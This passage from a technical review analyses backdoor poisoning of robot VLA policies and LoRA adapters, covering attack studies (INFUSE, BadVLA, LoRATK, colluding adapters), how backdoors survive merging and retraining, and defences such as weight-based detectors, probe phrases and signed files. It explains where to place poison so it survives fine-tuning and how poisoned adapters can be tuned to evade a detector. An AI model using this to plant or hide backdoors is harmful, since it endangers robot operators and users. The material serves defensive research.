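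The first attack failed because the model evidently still had access to the user's instruction when it wrote the command. If the software had passed on only the intermediate reasoning, nothing would have corrected the mistake. Most of the VLA attacks above do not face this obstacle, because their poisoned demonstrations train the policy's action output directly. A VLA that writes out a plan before acting might be harder to attack through the plan alone.

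Even the successful version needed much more poisoned data than the VLA attacks, with the backdoor in about 300 of the 800 training examples (37.5%). The trigger was also an ordinary phrase, "robot car", which a user might say by accident, and an unexplained left turn would give the owner a reason to investigate.

### Does clean performance survive on a real robot?

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small open VLA, to pick up a Lego brick with an inexpensive arm and place it on a black square. They added zero, one or three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones. Each poisoned demonstration paired a trigger word with a command to hold a fixed pose. They tested each version of the policy in 30 clean runs and 90 runs with the trigger word.

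| Poisoned demonstrations | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

The first row shows that the unfamiliar word alone nearly halved success in an unpoisoned policy, so only the further drop from 27.8% is evidence of a backdoor. That drop is still large. With one poisoned demonstration, the arm moved much as it normally would but rarely finished the task. In a routine test, a tester could mistake this for ordinary trouble with an odd instruction. With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm went to the planted pose and stayed there.

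Three poisoned demonstrations are about 1% of this small dataset, and it is unclear whether the number or the percentage matters. Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. They also discuss an open collection of robot data with about 22,900 runs. An attacker would have to contribute about 230 poisoned runs to it if the percentage matters, but perhaps only a handful if the number does.

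The experiment showed no clear loss of clean performance, but it could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points. With 30 runs per policy and a success rate of 50%, the standard error for each policy is about nine points. Bühler and Schutera attribute that success rate to the difficulty of the task, a 30-second time limit, modest computing power and noise in the hardware.

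## What happens to a backdoor when adapters are swapped, merged or retrained

A robot that works from a library of adapters runs a different policy after every swap. Whether a backdoor comes along depends first on where it sits in the weights. For one layer, write $W_0$ for the clean base weights, $C_k$ for the change that a clean adapter for task $k$ adds, and $P$ for the change that carries the backdoor. With a clean base and a clean adapter, the layer uses

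$$W=W_0+C_k$$

Since a swap changes only the adapter, $P$ disappears only if it belongs to the one that the operator removes.

| Where the poison is | Weights in use | What an observer would see at a swap |
|---|---|---|
| In the file of adapter 1 | $W_0+C_1+P$ with adapter 1, $W_0+C_k$ with any other | The trigger stops working when adapter 1 is unloaded and works again when it returns |
| In adapter 1, after someone merged it into the base | $W_0+C_1+P+C_k$ | The trigger goes on working under every later adapter |
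| In the base model | $W_0+P+C_k$ | No change: the trigger works under every adapter |
| In a dataset or reward that several tasks share | $W_0+C_k+P_k$, with a separate $P_k$ in each adapter | The trigger works under every adapter trained on that source and stops under any other |
| In a combination of adapters 1 and 2 | $W_0+C_1+C_2$ | Nothing with either adapter alone; the behaviour appears when both are active |

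The same table applies to an unconditional change, except that the observer has to look for a shifted preference rather than a response to a trigger. Swapping adapters may not show whether the poison is in the base model or in a shared dataset, because the two can look the same after the swap.

The formulas describe one layer, but a VLA has many, and an adapter in the later layers can weaken or strengthen the effect of a $P$ that is still present in the earlier ones. The table therefore shows where the poison is, but only experiments can establish whether it still works.

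### Removing or retraining a poisoned adapter

Unloading a poisoned adapter removes its backdoor from the weights, because the base weights $W_0$ never changed, but it does not undo what the robot has already done. Suppose a poisoned GRIP adapter in RoboBRIDGE closes the gripper too loosely. The controller then loads a clean MOVE adapter, the arm starts moving, and the object falls. An observer might blame the MOVE adapter because it was loaded when the object fell.

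When an operator merges adapter 1 into the base model, its backdoor becomes part of the base. This is easy to overlook, and any new adapters are then trained on a backdoored model. The operator can restore the original base, apart from rounding error, by subtracting adapter 1, but only with the exact file that was merged. Subtracting a later version leaves the difference between the two versions in the base.

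Retraining can mean two things. A new adapter trained from zero on clean data has no connection to the old file, so the backdoor is gone. If the operator instead continues to train the poisoned adapter on clean demonstrations, the backdoor may survive. In the rank-one example from the discussion of adapter backdoors, the adapter adds $s\,b\,(a\cdot x)$ to the layer's output $y$. For a training error $L$, the gradient with respect to the backdoor's strength $s$ is

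$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=(a\cdot x)\left(b\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)$$

A triggered input has a projection $a\cdot x$ of 1 and an ordinary one has 0.02. Other things being equal, a clean example therefore produces a gradient on $s$ one-fiftieth the size of a triggered example's. Adam, the usual optimiser, enlarges weak gradients, so the real difference is smaller, but it may still help explain why Huang and colleagues found that most of their merged backdoor survived further training on clean data.

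An unconditional change is less protected from retraining. If every input has a projection of 0.5, each clean example pushes on $s$ 25 times as hard as in the triggered case, and demonstrations that contradict the planted preference will tend to correct it. Reinforcement learning with a sparse success reward would not correct it if both ways of doing the task succeed. These predictions come from a linear idealisation, and none of the robot studies discussed here measured how well an unconditional change persists.

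### A backdoor in the base model

Users train adapters after they receive the base model, so a backdoor in the base model has to survive that training. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes INFUSE, an attack designed to do this. The attacker controls the base model until its release and has no access to the users' data or training afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned clean VLAs on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision encoder, the language model and the layer between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs actions and the part that reads the robot's joint positions. The INFUSE attack puts the backdoor only in the parts that hardly change. The trigger is an everyday object such as a blue mug.

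They poisoned the base models on LIBERO-90, the 90 LIBERO tasks outside the four usual suites, and then fine-tuned them on clean data as a user would. They fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on the four suites. They fine-tuned SpatialVLA on Bridge, a dataset from a different robot, and tested it in SimplerEnv, another simulator. The physical tests used OpenVLA-OFT on a Franka arm with three tabletop tasks. The success rates below are averages over the suites or tasks in each test.

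| Test after clean fine-tuning | Untampered policy, success without trigger | INFUSE, success without / with trigger | INFUSE, attack success | BadVLA, success without / with trigger | BadVLA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% / 3.1% | 95.3% | 87.1% / 62.2% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% / 8.2% | 85.9% | 88.5% / 48.6% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% / 0.7% | 91.7% | 41.3% / 21.9% | 39.4% |
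| OpenVLA-OFT, physical arm | 29.3% | 28.3% / 5.3% | 79.8% | 28.0% / 19.0% | 36.6% |

On OpenVLA, clean success drops by little more than one point, but the robot almost never finishes a task when the mug is in view. On π0.5, clean success drops by about six points. A user with an untampered copy to compare against might notice that larger drop, but few users would have one.

Attack success here is calculated with the formula used for BadVLA, which measures how far task success falls, whether or not the robot performs a planted behaviour. On the physical arm, the 79.8% figure means that the mug lowered task success from 28.3% to 5.3%, so most runs failed even without it. The formula also counts general damage to the policy as attack success. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues put the backdoor only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. After clean training, that policy succeeded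 in 76.0% of LIBERO-Object runs without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger evidently did nothing, yet the formula gives an attack success of 15.3%, because both figures are well below the untampered policy's success rate.

Attack success in these controls depended heavily on where the poison was placed. On LIBERO, it averaged 10.8% with the backdoor in the most changeable parts of the model, 42.2% with the backdoor spread over the whole model, and 95.3% with INFUSE. The four LIBERO suites are also the closest thing in this literature to a test of one poisoned base model under several adaptations. INFUSE's attack success was above 91% on each suite, so fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor with any of the four clean datasets.

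The main text of *Inject Once Survive Later* does not specify whether the users in this experiment trained adapters or all the weights, which matters for a library of adapters. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the poisoned weights, though INFUSE relies on them changing very little. A LoRA adapter on a frozen base leaves those weights intact and can only add a change that happens to cancel the backdoor's effect, which training on clean demonstrations does little to produce. The backdoor therefore seems at least as likely to survive adapter training as full fine-tuning, though a direct measurement would be better than this inference.

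The figures for BadVLA conflict with the paper that introduced it, *BadVLA*, which reports that the attack is robust to fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA relies on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning, and their experiments removed that influence. The amount and kind of retraining probably differed as well. Even in the tests less favourable to the attack, clean fine-tuning did not fully restore the model. OpenVLA with BadVLA still lost about 25 points of success when the trigger appeared, and its clean success on LIBERO-Goal was only 75.5%, against 95.5% for the untampered policy. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against both attacks, describes INFUSE as the one that persists after clean adaptation.

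Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by resetting some of the model's modules. With 20% of the modules reset, attack success fell from 95.3% to 90.4% and clean success from 95.0% to 93.2%. A user who compares the weights before and after fine-tuning faces a related difficulty. The comparison gives

$$(W_0+P+C_k)-(W_0+P)=C_k$$

which contains no trace of $P$. Only a copy of the base model from before the poisoning would reveal it, and if the publisher of the base model is the attacker, no such copy need be public.

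### Shared demonstrations and rewards

If a team trains ten adapters on demonstrations from one contaminated collection, or with one falsified reward model, each adapter may independently learn the planted behaviour, while the base model stays clean. Deleting an adapter removes its backdoor only until the team retrains it on the same source.

The copies need not be equally strong. Xu and colleagues' results for a trigger word at the lowest poisoning rate would fit one training run in three learning the backdoor. Suppose a team trains three adapters under such conditions, independently of one another. Then

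$$P(\text{all three})=\left(\tfrac13\right)^3\approx4\%,\qquad P(\text{none})=\left(\tfrac23\right)^3\approx30\%$$

which leaves about 67% for a mixture, with the backdoor in one or two of the three adapters. An observer who saw the behaviour vanish at a swap would naturally suspect the file that had just been unloaded, when the fault lay in the data behind all three.

A false reward may also matter only for some tasks. A reward model that favours a rough grip will affect adapters for picking up cups but will have little effect on those for pressing buttons. The robot experiments described earlier each examined how one contaminated source affected one policy, so they do not show how many adapters in a library would pick up the same backdoor.

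### Merging a poisoned adapter with clean ones

The evidence on merging comes from language models. In an early study, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) merged a mathematics adapter with a programming adapter on Llama-2-7B. They had poisoned one of the two so that the model would mention a chosen brand in answers about a certain company.

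They added the two thin matrices of each adapter separately. With the subscripts $c$ for the clean adapter and $p$ for the poisoned one, the merged change is

$$(B_c+B_p)(A_c+A_p)=B_cA_c+B_pA_p+B_cA_p+B_pA_c$$

Merging keeps the poisoned product $B_pA_p$ at full strength but adds two cross-terms that neither adapter contained. When the mathematics adapter was poisoned, the planted brand appeared in 92.5% of the relevant answers before the merge and 80% after it. When the programming adapter was poisoned, the rate fell from 85% to 55%. Since the poisoned product was undiluted, the clean adapter's own change and the cross-terms must have weakened the backdoor.

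All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had 40 questions. With so few questions, chance could explain the drop to 80%, but hardly the drop to 55%. Both merged models still did better than plain Llama-2 on mathematics and programming, so a user who merged the adapters to get both skills would have had no obvious reason to complain. On programming, the merged models scored 19.8% and 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for plain Llama-2 and 22.8% for a merger of two clean adapters.

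Liu and colleagues also tried merging as a defence. They trained an adapter on harmless answers to questions that contained the trigger, then merged it with the poisoned mathematics adapter. The planted brand still appeared in 75% of answers. Merging with an ordinary programming adapter had already lowered the rate to 80%, so knowing the trigger helped the defender very little at first. Doubling the defensive training data lowered the rate further but did not remove the backdoor.

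Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when an operator keeps the adapters but updates the model beneath them. They moved both poisoned adapters to Llama-2-chat, a version of the model with further training, including safety training. The planted brand appeared in 60% of answers with the mathematics adapter and 15% with the programming adapter. The clean mathematics adapter still improved the new model's mathematics, whereas the clean programming adapter made its programming slightly worse. The backdoor seems to have transferred better when the useful skill also transferred, though two adapters provide only a hint of this pattern.

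*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, examines an attacker who trains one adapter containing only a backdoor, merges it with adapters that other people have shared, and uploads the results as improved versions. The planted behaviours included insulting the user and refusing to answer. Liu and colleagues compared the simplest merging method with several others, and recommended one of the others as the most dependable for an attacker.

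| Base model and task | Task score, clean adapter | Simple merger, task score / backdoor success | Recommended merger, task score / backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, common-sense questions | 87.5 | 85.9 / 55.3% | 84.7 / 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 43.7 | 18.6 / 96.4% | 34.0 / 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 65.0 | 60.2 / 84.8% | 62.5 / 98.1% |
| Mistral-7B, common-sense questions | 86.2 | 75.2 / 68.7% | 85.7 / 72.6% |
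| Mistral-7B, programming | 34.3 | 3.0 / 96.3% | 26.3 / 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B, medical questions | 60.0 | 21.6 / 98.7% | 57.5 / 99.4% |

Merging did not reliably dilute the backdoor. The simple mergers for programming weakened the programming skill far more than the backdoor. On Mistral, the programming score fell from 34.3 to 3.0, while the backdoor worked 96.3% of the time. Nobody would keep an adapter that scored so poorly, which protects users in practice. The recommended merger removes much of that protection because it lowered scores by three points or less on the question-answering tasks, though still by eight to ten points on programming.

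These scores are averages over task adapters that modify different sets of layers, and the two base models had different triggers, so the Llama and Mistral rows are not directly comparable. The recommended merging method was not always the best. On Mistral, an earlier method scored 30.1 on programming with the same backdoor success.

Merging adapters involves the same algebra in a VLA as in a language model, but the tests of success differ. A language model can insult the user in one answer, whereas a robot has to keep up a planted behaviour over many steps while the camera view changes. Clean robot skills may also interfere with one another more than mathematics and programming do, since they all control the same arm. If merging damages the ordinary skill, as it did with programming, the damage would at least show up in the clean success rate.

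### The averaged adapter in RoboBRIDGE

RoboBRIDGE's fallback for a skill without its own adapter, the average of all the registered ones, merges adapters while the robot is running. Suppose there are five, and the first is poisoned. The average of the five weight changes is

$$\tfrac15\left(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_3A_3+B_4A_4+B_5A_5\right)$$

which keeps one fifth of the poisoned change. Software can also average the thin matrices separately and then multiply the results:

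$$\tfrac1{25}\,(B_1+\dots+B_5)(A_1+\dots+A_5)$$

Multiplying this out gives a sum of 25 products, each scaled by 1/25. One is the poisoned adapter's change, four are the clean adapters' changes, and the other 20 are cross-terms that pair one adapter's $B$ with another's $A$. Eight of the cross-terms contain one poisoned matrix.

In the rank-one picture, these eight have specific effects. The poisoned $A_1$ responds to the trigger, so when it is paired with a clean $B_2$, the trigger produces a little of another skill's movement. The poisoned $B_1$ pushes towards the attacker's action, so when it is paired with a clean $A_2$, ordinary scenes produce a little of that push without the trigger.

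Averaging the matrices separately also makes the result depend on how each adapter is factored. Multiplying $A_1$ by 10 and dividing $B_1$ by 10 changes the average, even though the adapter behaves exactly as before because the product is the same. Two files that no behavioural test could tell apart can therefore produce different fallback policies.

Yoon and colleagues write the fallback as the mean of the weight changes but do not describe how their code computes it. If the code follows the equation, the one-fifth figure applies, and with two adapters, as in their GR00T experiments, the fallback keeps half of a poisoned change. If the code averages the matrices separately, the fallback with two adapters keeps a quarter of the change plus cross-terms.

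The fallback would reduce the push of length 5 from the rank-one example as follows:

| Registered adapters | Push, weight changes averaged | Push, matrices averaged separately (poisoned product only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

No one has measured how any of these reductions affects a robot backdoor. Cutting the push to a fifth may not cut the attack's success rate to a fifth. In a policy that picks the highest-scoring of several discrete actions, as OpenVLA does, a push may have no effect below some threshold and its full effect above it. Averaging also shrinks the clean skills by the same factor, so the averaged policy may perform too poorly at every task for the backdoor to matter. The 2024 language-model merging experiments do not answer the question, because they added the matrices without dividing, which left the poisoned product at full strength.

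The fallback can also let a backdoor affect more of the robot. RoboBRIDGE confines a poisoned GRIP adapter to the gripper, but Yoon and colleagues describe such restrictions only for MOVE and GRIP. If a step such as ROTATE falls back on the average and the controller lets the arm move freely, the poisoned GRIP adapter would partly influence the arm. The robot would then behave oddly during a skill that has no adapter of its own.

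### Adapters that are harmful only together

In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) tested three language models and found that two adapters which appear harmless on their own can make a model unsafe when combined. Testing each adapter separately would miss this, because neither contains the harmful behaviour by itself. When Ding combined either adapter with an unrelated clean one, the model stayed about as safe as with the clean adapter alone, so an observer would have to come across the right pair to see the harmful behaviour.

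The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the library. Fifty adapters form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a public collection of 10,000 forms almost 50 million pairs. Language model users freely combine adapters from public collections, so nobody can test every combination in advance.

A robot's operator is in a better position, since the controller determines which combinations of adapters can occur. A system that loads one adapter at a time never combines them. In the design by He and colleagues, a fast and a slow adapter are always active together, so the operator can test them together. RoboBRIDGE's fallback combines every registered adapter in one average. The operator can test that average, but the test no longer applies once someone registers a new adapter or replaces an old one.

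## Screening an adapter before it is installed

An adapter file contains every weight it will add to the policy, so an operator can examine it before the robot loads it. Some screening methods examine only the file, and others run the adapter on test inputs. These methods cannot find a backdoor in the base model. An operator who receives a policy with the adapter already merged into it must first recover the weight change by subtracting a trusted copy of the base weights.

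### Singular values and spectral entropy

A LoRA weight change $BA$ of rank $r$ is always a sum of $r$ rank-one pieces:

$$BA=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots+\sigma_ru_rv_r^\top$$

Each piece works like the rank-one adapter described earlier, with input direction $v_j$, output direction $u_j$ and strength $\sigma_j$. The strengths are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. The $v_j$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_j$. A backdoor that was exactly rank-one would add one strong piece to the weaker ones that carry the ordinary skill.

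Spectral entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread over the pieces. Divide each singular value by their total to get its share $\pi_j$, then compute

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{r}\pi_j\ln\pi_j$$

Four equal singular values have an entropy of 1.39. If the values are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy drops to 1.07, and if only one value is nonzero, the entropy is 0. A dominant backdoor should therefore lower the entropy. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}$.

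These quantities depend only on the product of $A$ and $B$, so an attacker cannot change them by scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor. But an adapter for a harmless skill can also have one dominant direction, so the quantities are of little use without clean adapters to compare with.

### A classifier trained on thousands of adapters

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The network's input is the full product $BA$ for matrices in the attention part of each layer, where a language model combines information from different words. For Llama-2-7B, this is 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096 numbers. The poisoned adapters were trained on data in which 5% of the examples contained backdoors, which made the model, for example, write toxic text or always give the same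 label.

Accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% on seven language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The network needs retraining whenever its input size changes, but this may not require thousands of adapters, since it still reached 97% accuracy when trained on 100.

Sun and colleagues also tested the classifier on adapters unlike those it was trained on. The table gives accuracy and AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

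| Training adapters | Test adapters | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, ranks 8 to 2048 | 96–100% | 0.995–1.000 |
| LoRA | Three close variants of LoRA | 99–100% | 1.000 |
| LoRA | AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training | 50% | 0.000 |
| One kind of attack | Another kind | 50–95% | 0.66–0.99 |
| Three kinds of attack | A fourth kind | 90–95% | 0.92–0.99 |

When trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, the classifier had an accuracy below 65% in 11 of 12 combinations. It was often better at ranking adapters by how likely they were to be poisoned than at classifying them. When it was trained on backdoors triggered by an inserted sentence and tested on backdoors triggered by a biblical writing style, its accuracy was 64% but its AUC was 0.965, so most of the errors came from a misplaced cut-off. A few labelled examples of the new attack could correct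 the cut-off, but a defender facing an unknown attack has none. The better results in the last row also required a different training method and averaging three classifiers.

On AdaLoRA adapters, the classifier trained on LoRA had an AUC of 0, meaning it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Random guessing would give an AUC near 0.5, so the two groups did differ, but in the opposite direction from the LoRA adapters. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA files separated them perfectly. The network trained on LoRA had therefore not learned a general signature of poisoning.

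An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and adjust a poisoned adapter until the copy accepts it. In one such test, 65% of the poisoned adapters passed the real detector. The poisoned adapters' ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%, and the backdoor worked 79% of the time on average. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker must give up a lot of performance to evade detection, but these figures suggest the loss is modest. Even if the backdoor always worked in the 35% that the detector caught, it must have worked about 68% of the time in those that passed, assuming the 65% and 79% figures describe the same adapters.

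### Twenty numbers instead of a neural network

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in a single layer. The five statistics are the largest singular value, its share of the total, the spectral entropy, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are far more extreme than the rest. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, then classifies the adapter.

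Each of three language models with two to three billion parameters had its own detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on 50 new ones of each kind. The detectors made no mistakes. But the test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the detectors would catch new kinds of attack, which PEFTGuard struggled to detect. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6% could also produce no false alarms on 50 clean adapters.

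No single statistic was enough to detect the backdoors on all three models. Averaged over the four matrices, spectral entropy had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.82, and kurtosis between 0.79 and 0.98. The AUCs for the largest singular value and the norm never exceeded 0.65. The backdoors affected the distribution of the weight change more than its size.

### Weight norms

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found nearly the reverse. The adapters in this study only had to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. Each backdoor made the adapter call an injection harmless if the trigger phrase came before it. Lelle compared 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model. The most successful statistic was the standard deviation, across the 196 adapted matrices, of the Frobenius norm of $BA$ corrected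 for matrix size. It separated the two groups perfectly, while measures of how far a few singular values dominate scored close to chance. Entropy did better than those measures, with an AUC of 0.92 in the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after the attention step.

The results may disagree because the clean adapters differed. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same data, so even a slight change in norm stands out. The clean adapters used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, and their norms probably varied for many harmless reasons. A public collection of adapters is much more like the second group than the first.

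Lelle's perfect score also depends on a small margin, with the lowest poisoned value 1% above the highest clean one. That gap is about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same distribution would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the other four and causing a false alarm. Adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples, too few to create a working backdoor, also scored above every clean one. That might help a defender who wants to detect failed attempts, but it suggests the statistic responds to contradictory training examples whether or not they produce a backdoor.

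On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the spread of the norms had an AUC of only 0.645, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The random starting values of training changed the norms more than the poison did, and none of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. On Llama 3.2 1B, the spread of the norms again didn't help, but four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With groups that small, a meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly by chance one time in ten. One of the four compares the size of $B$ with the size of $A$, and an attacker can change their relative size at will by rescaling the two matrices.

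The cut-off also depends on the adapter's rank. The cut-off for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Since the rank is easy to read from the files, a defender can use clean reference adapters to set a cut-off for each rank.

Lelle also traced which matrices carried the backdoor in one adapter. Replacing the output of one type of feed-forward matrix in four successive layers with a clean adapter's output cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector examine only attention matrices, but VLA adapters often cover every linear layer. A detector for VLA adapters would need to examine the feed-forward layers too, and the action expert if the model has one.

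### Choosing probe inputs

Lelle's second detector runs the adapter. It puts each of about 20 probe phrases in front of known injections and measures how often the adapter calls the injections harmless. It then computes the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. The gap is large if the backdoor responds to only one phrase, and the average rises if it responds to many.

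Cut-offs from Qwen 1.5B correctly classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters in the test. This detector seems to transfer between base models better than the norm statistics do, though the Qwen 7B and Llama groups each contained only one clean adapter.

The success of screening depends on which phrases are tested. The trigger in the main experiments cited a section of an RFC, a numbered document that defines internet standards. Lelle first expected the adapters to learn the form of the sentence, so that any technical citation would set off the backdoor. The table shows how often different phrases set it off in adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples.

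| Phrase before the injection | Qwen 1.5B, one adapter | Llama 1B, average of two adapters |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% | 94% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 24% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 25% |
| Another standard, with a section number | 20% | 46% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 21% |

The Qwen adapter learned the token "RFC", and the form of the citation made little difference. The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, learned the trigger's first word, "per". They responded to at least 84% of injections after phrases that began with "per", and to at most 10% after other phrases. One random phrase worked because it started with "perfunctory", whose first token in Llama is "per".

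Probes that put 50 different words in one kind of sentence therefore cover more than probes that put the same few words in 50 kinds of sentence. The set should include common words as well as rare ones. The defender also needs to run the probes separately on each base model, because the same poisoned data can produce different effective triggers in different models.

On Qwen 1.5B, probes without any RFC citation still caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic, and missed only weak backdoors. A second trigger, made of ordinary words, was much harder to find because the adapters learned to respond only to several of its words together. When the probes included no similar phrase, the gap was no larger for the three poisoned adapters than for a clean one. The average rate still identified two of the three, and the third was right at the cut-off. No fixed list can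 cover such phrases, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million ordered pairs. A program that searches for suspicious phrases might do better, and in a first trial one separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones.

An operator could probe a VLA in a similar way without moving the arm, by giving it recorded camera images and instructions and comparing its actions with and without an added word. For visual triggers, the DropVLA results suggest varying the position of an added mark before its shape or size. However, a clean policy may also react to strange words, as Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned SmolVLA did, which would raise the scores of clean adapters. The tester would also have to decide which differences count as suspicious, because OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at every step, whereas Lelle's adapters can give only two answers.

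### From language models to robot policies

Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, is the closest model to a robot policy that these detectors have been tested on. PEFTGuard classified adapters for this model with 99.3% accuracy. The trigger was a phrase in the question, and the planted answer was always the same word. OpenVLA also outputs tokens, so PEFTGuard might work on OpenVLA adapters if it were retrained. But a backdoor that produces a long sequence of movements could change the weights quite differently from one that produces a fixed word.

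The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to how the researchers prepared their adapters. Lelle added the poisoned examples to the full clean dataset, so the poisoned adapters were trained on more examples than the clean ones, some with contradictory labels. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list their clean adapters by dataset but their poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate. If the poisoned adapters came from fewer datasets, the detector could have learned to recognise those datasets instead of the poisoning. A good control would be adapters trained on the trigger phrases with correct answers. If a detector flagged those too, it would be responding to unusual data, and it could also flag harmless robot adapters whose training data included a new camera angle or a demonstrator who moves slowly.

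A robotics team would also need its own reference set. Lyngset and colleagues trained each configuration of their tiny robot adapters 100 times, producing about as many files as PEFTGuard needs. Doing the same for a VLA with billions of parameters would take far more compute, and half of the adapters would have to contain backdoors of the kind the team expects.

Unconditional changes are even harder to detect. If an adapter always grips too hard, the gap between probes stays near zero. A classifier that reads weights needs no trigger, but it needs labelled examples of the changed preference, and a rough grip may look like any other skill. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) uses the weights of language-model adapters to test whether each adapter matches the skill in its description. Its method reaches an AUC of 0.905 on 537 new adapters but cannot check the individual instructions within a skill.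 A robot version might catch an adapter described as opening drawers that actually contains a throwing skill, but it would probably miss one that opens drawers and passes too close to people.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses another test that requires no trigger. It measures how stable the model's internal direction for refusing requests remains once the adapter is active. This direction was much less stable with each of five backdoored language-model adapters than with a clean one. A policy that outputs only movements does not refuse requests, so the test would need some other reference behaviour.

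### False alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned files are rare. Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches every poisoned file but also flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 files, it flags all 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flagged files that are poisoned is

$$\frac{100}{100+999}\approx9\%$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to raise this share to one half. Showing that a detector achieves this rate requires testing it on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 50 per base model, and Lelle used four.

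Lelle proposes flagging a file if either the norms or the probes look suspicious, which catches more backdoors but also flags more clean files. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, this rule flags about 2% of clean files, and under 5% of the flagged files are poisoned. Requiring both tests to flag a file reduces the false alarms to about 10 among the 100,000 files, and 91% of the flagged files are poisoned. The 91% figure assumes that both tests catch every poisoned file and that clean files flagged by one test are no more likely to be flagged by the other.

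False alarms matter less to a robotics team than to a public repository. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a team that installs 20 adapters a year would get about one false alarm every five years, and could test that adapter in robot rollouts. The source of the files also matters. If 1 in 10 adapters from an unknown publisher were poisoned, 92% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned.

### Signed files

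An operator can use a digital signature to check which source a file came from. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. In Lelle's threat model, users can check the base model by its hash but have no independent way to verify who made an adapter or how. A signature would let them verify who made it, but not how.

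A signature doesn't show what the adapter does. A team that unknowingly trained on altered demonstrations would put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The signature is more useful if the supplier also signs a record of the base model, the demonstrations and the reward code. If one adapter turns out to be poisoned, the operator can use these records to find every other adapter from the same source.

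A system such as RoboBRIDGE could also use hashes when it swaps adapters, by comparing each file's hash with a list of hashes of tested adapters before loading it. This would prevent the system from loading a file that an attacker replaced after inspection, provided the attacker cannot edit the list.

### Training within a trusted subspace

Another approach limits what a new adapter can learn. Suppose an operator already has several trusted adapters for the same base model. For one layer, let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span all the input directions those adapters respond to. Training then allows only weight changes of the form

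$$\Delta W=BA\,UU^\top$$

where $UU^\top$ removes the part of the input outside that span. If a trigger direction $a$ lies entirely outside, then $U^\top a=0$ and the adapter cannot respond to it.

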